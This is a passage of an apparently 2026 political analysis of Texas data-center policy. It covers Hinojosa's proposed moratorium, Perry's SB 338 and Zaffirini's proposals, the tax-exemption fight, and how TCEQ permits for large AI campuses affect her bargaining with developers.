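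TXP had no central list of data centers, so it estimated each site's value from its expected electricity use. The total includes sites still under construction and could be too high if companies cancel some or use less power than planned. The study measures property tax, while the repeal bills concern sales tax, so it is a better argument against stopping construction than for keeping the exemption. TXP also found that local tax breaks will cost billions of dollars more each year.

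Perry's bill is the best evidence that Republicans will accept regulation as well as higher taxes. He filed SB 338 on 12 November with 15 joint authors, enough for a majority of the Senate. Kirkpatrick appears to describe the same bill in *Bi-Partisan Bill To Regulate Data Centers Introduced In Austin*, as the work of 15 Republicans and one Democrat. The bill Kirkpatrick describes covers data centers of at least 100,000 square feet and would limit cities' property tax breaks to half of a site's eligible value. It would also let regulators halt construction or suspend certain permits when a company violates utility rules, which would give them a clear legal basis for stopping some projects already under way.

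Perry's bill overlaps with Hinojosa's demands on water and the grid, but she told the Houston station ABC13 after the election that she still wanted union jobs, La Nación reported. A union requirement seems much less likely to pass a Republican Senate.

Hinojosa's promise to give communities a say also needs legislation, because Texas counties have little power over development. When residents of Angelina County, in East Texas, commented on a proposed data center, county officials advised them to contact state lawmakers, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. One of Zaffirini's proposals would address county authority. Her proposed PUC permit could matter even more, because it would let the state decide directly whether a large site may be built, which it cannot do now.

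Hinojosa can veto a bill she considers too weak, and a Democratic House makes an override unlikely. But if she has promised to keep the moratorium until a law passes, a veto would prolong it, possibly until a special session. Senators who want construction to resume would have a reason to compromise with her only if the moratorium was stopping projects. If TCEQ ignored her letter or a court overruled it, those senators could wait.

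### Bargaining with developers

The industry has so far responded politely, though none of the statements described here accepted a moratorium. Jess Heck of the Data Center Coalition said the coalition was committed to advancing digital infrastructure in Texas, according to KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026). The coalition told Texas Public Radio's partner KUT that it looked forward to working with state leaders and communities on "responsible data center growth". The Dispute Index reported that the coalition also said its members would keep building.

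TD Cowen said, according to CNA, that the permits issued since the election made an early deal less likely by adding to Democratic pressure on Hinojosa. This seems right about the politics, because her supporters have watched TCEQ approve gas plants for two of the best-known companies in AI, and a quick compromise in January could look like continuing Abbott's policy.

The same permits could also weaken her bargaining position. A developer that has its air permit and generates its own power needs little from her, so the threat of a moratorium gives it little reason to make concessions. If TCEQ approves most of the large plants before 19 January, she will be negotiating mainly with smaller companies and latecomers.

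Both effects are plausible. Together they would make a deal harder, because Hinojosa would have more reason to demand concessions and the largest developers would have less reason to offer them. But developers want more than permits. OpenAI's campus may no longer need an air permit, but its owners still have to buy servers, which could cost far more without the tax exemption. Anthropic's campus needs both the exemption and a permit. Companies that connect to the grid will also depend for years on decisions by the PUC, whose members Hinojosa will gradually appoint.

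The exemption gives her limited leverage, however, because so many Republicans also want to end it. She may have more influence over the details, such as whether facilities that already qualify keep their tax break and how soon the change takes effect. Developers with permits care strongly about both, so they may still seek a deal with her.
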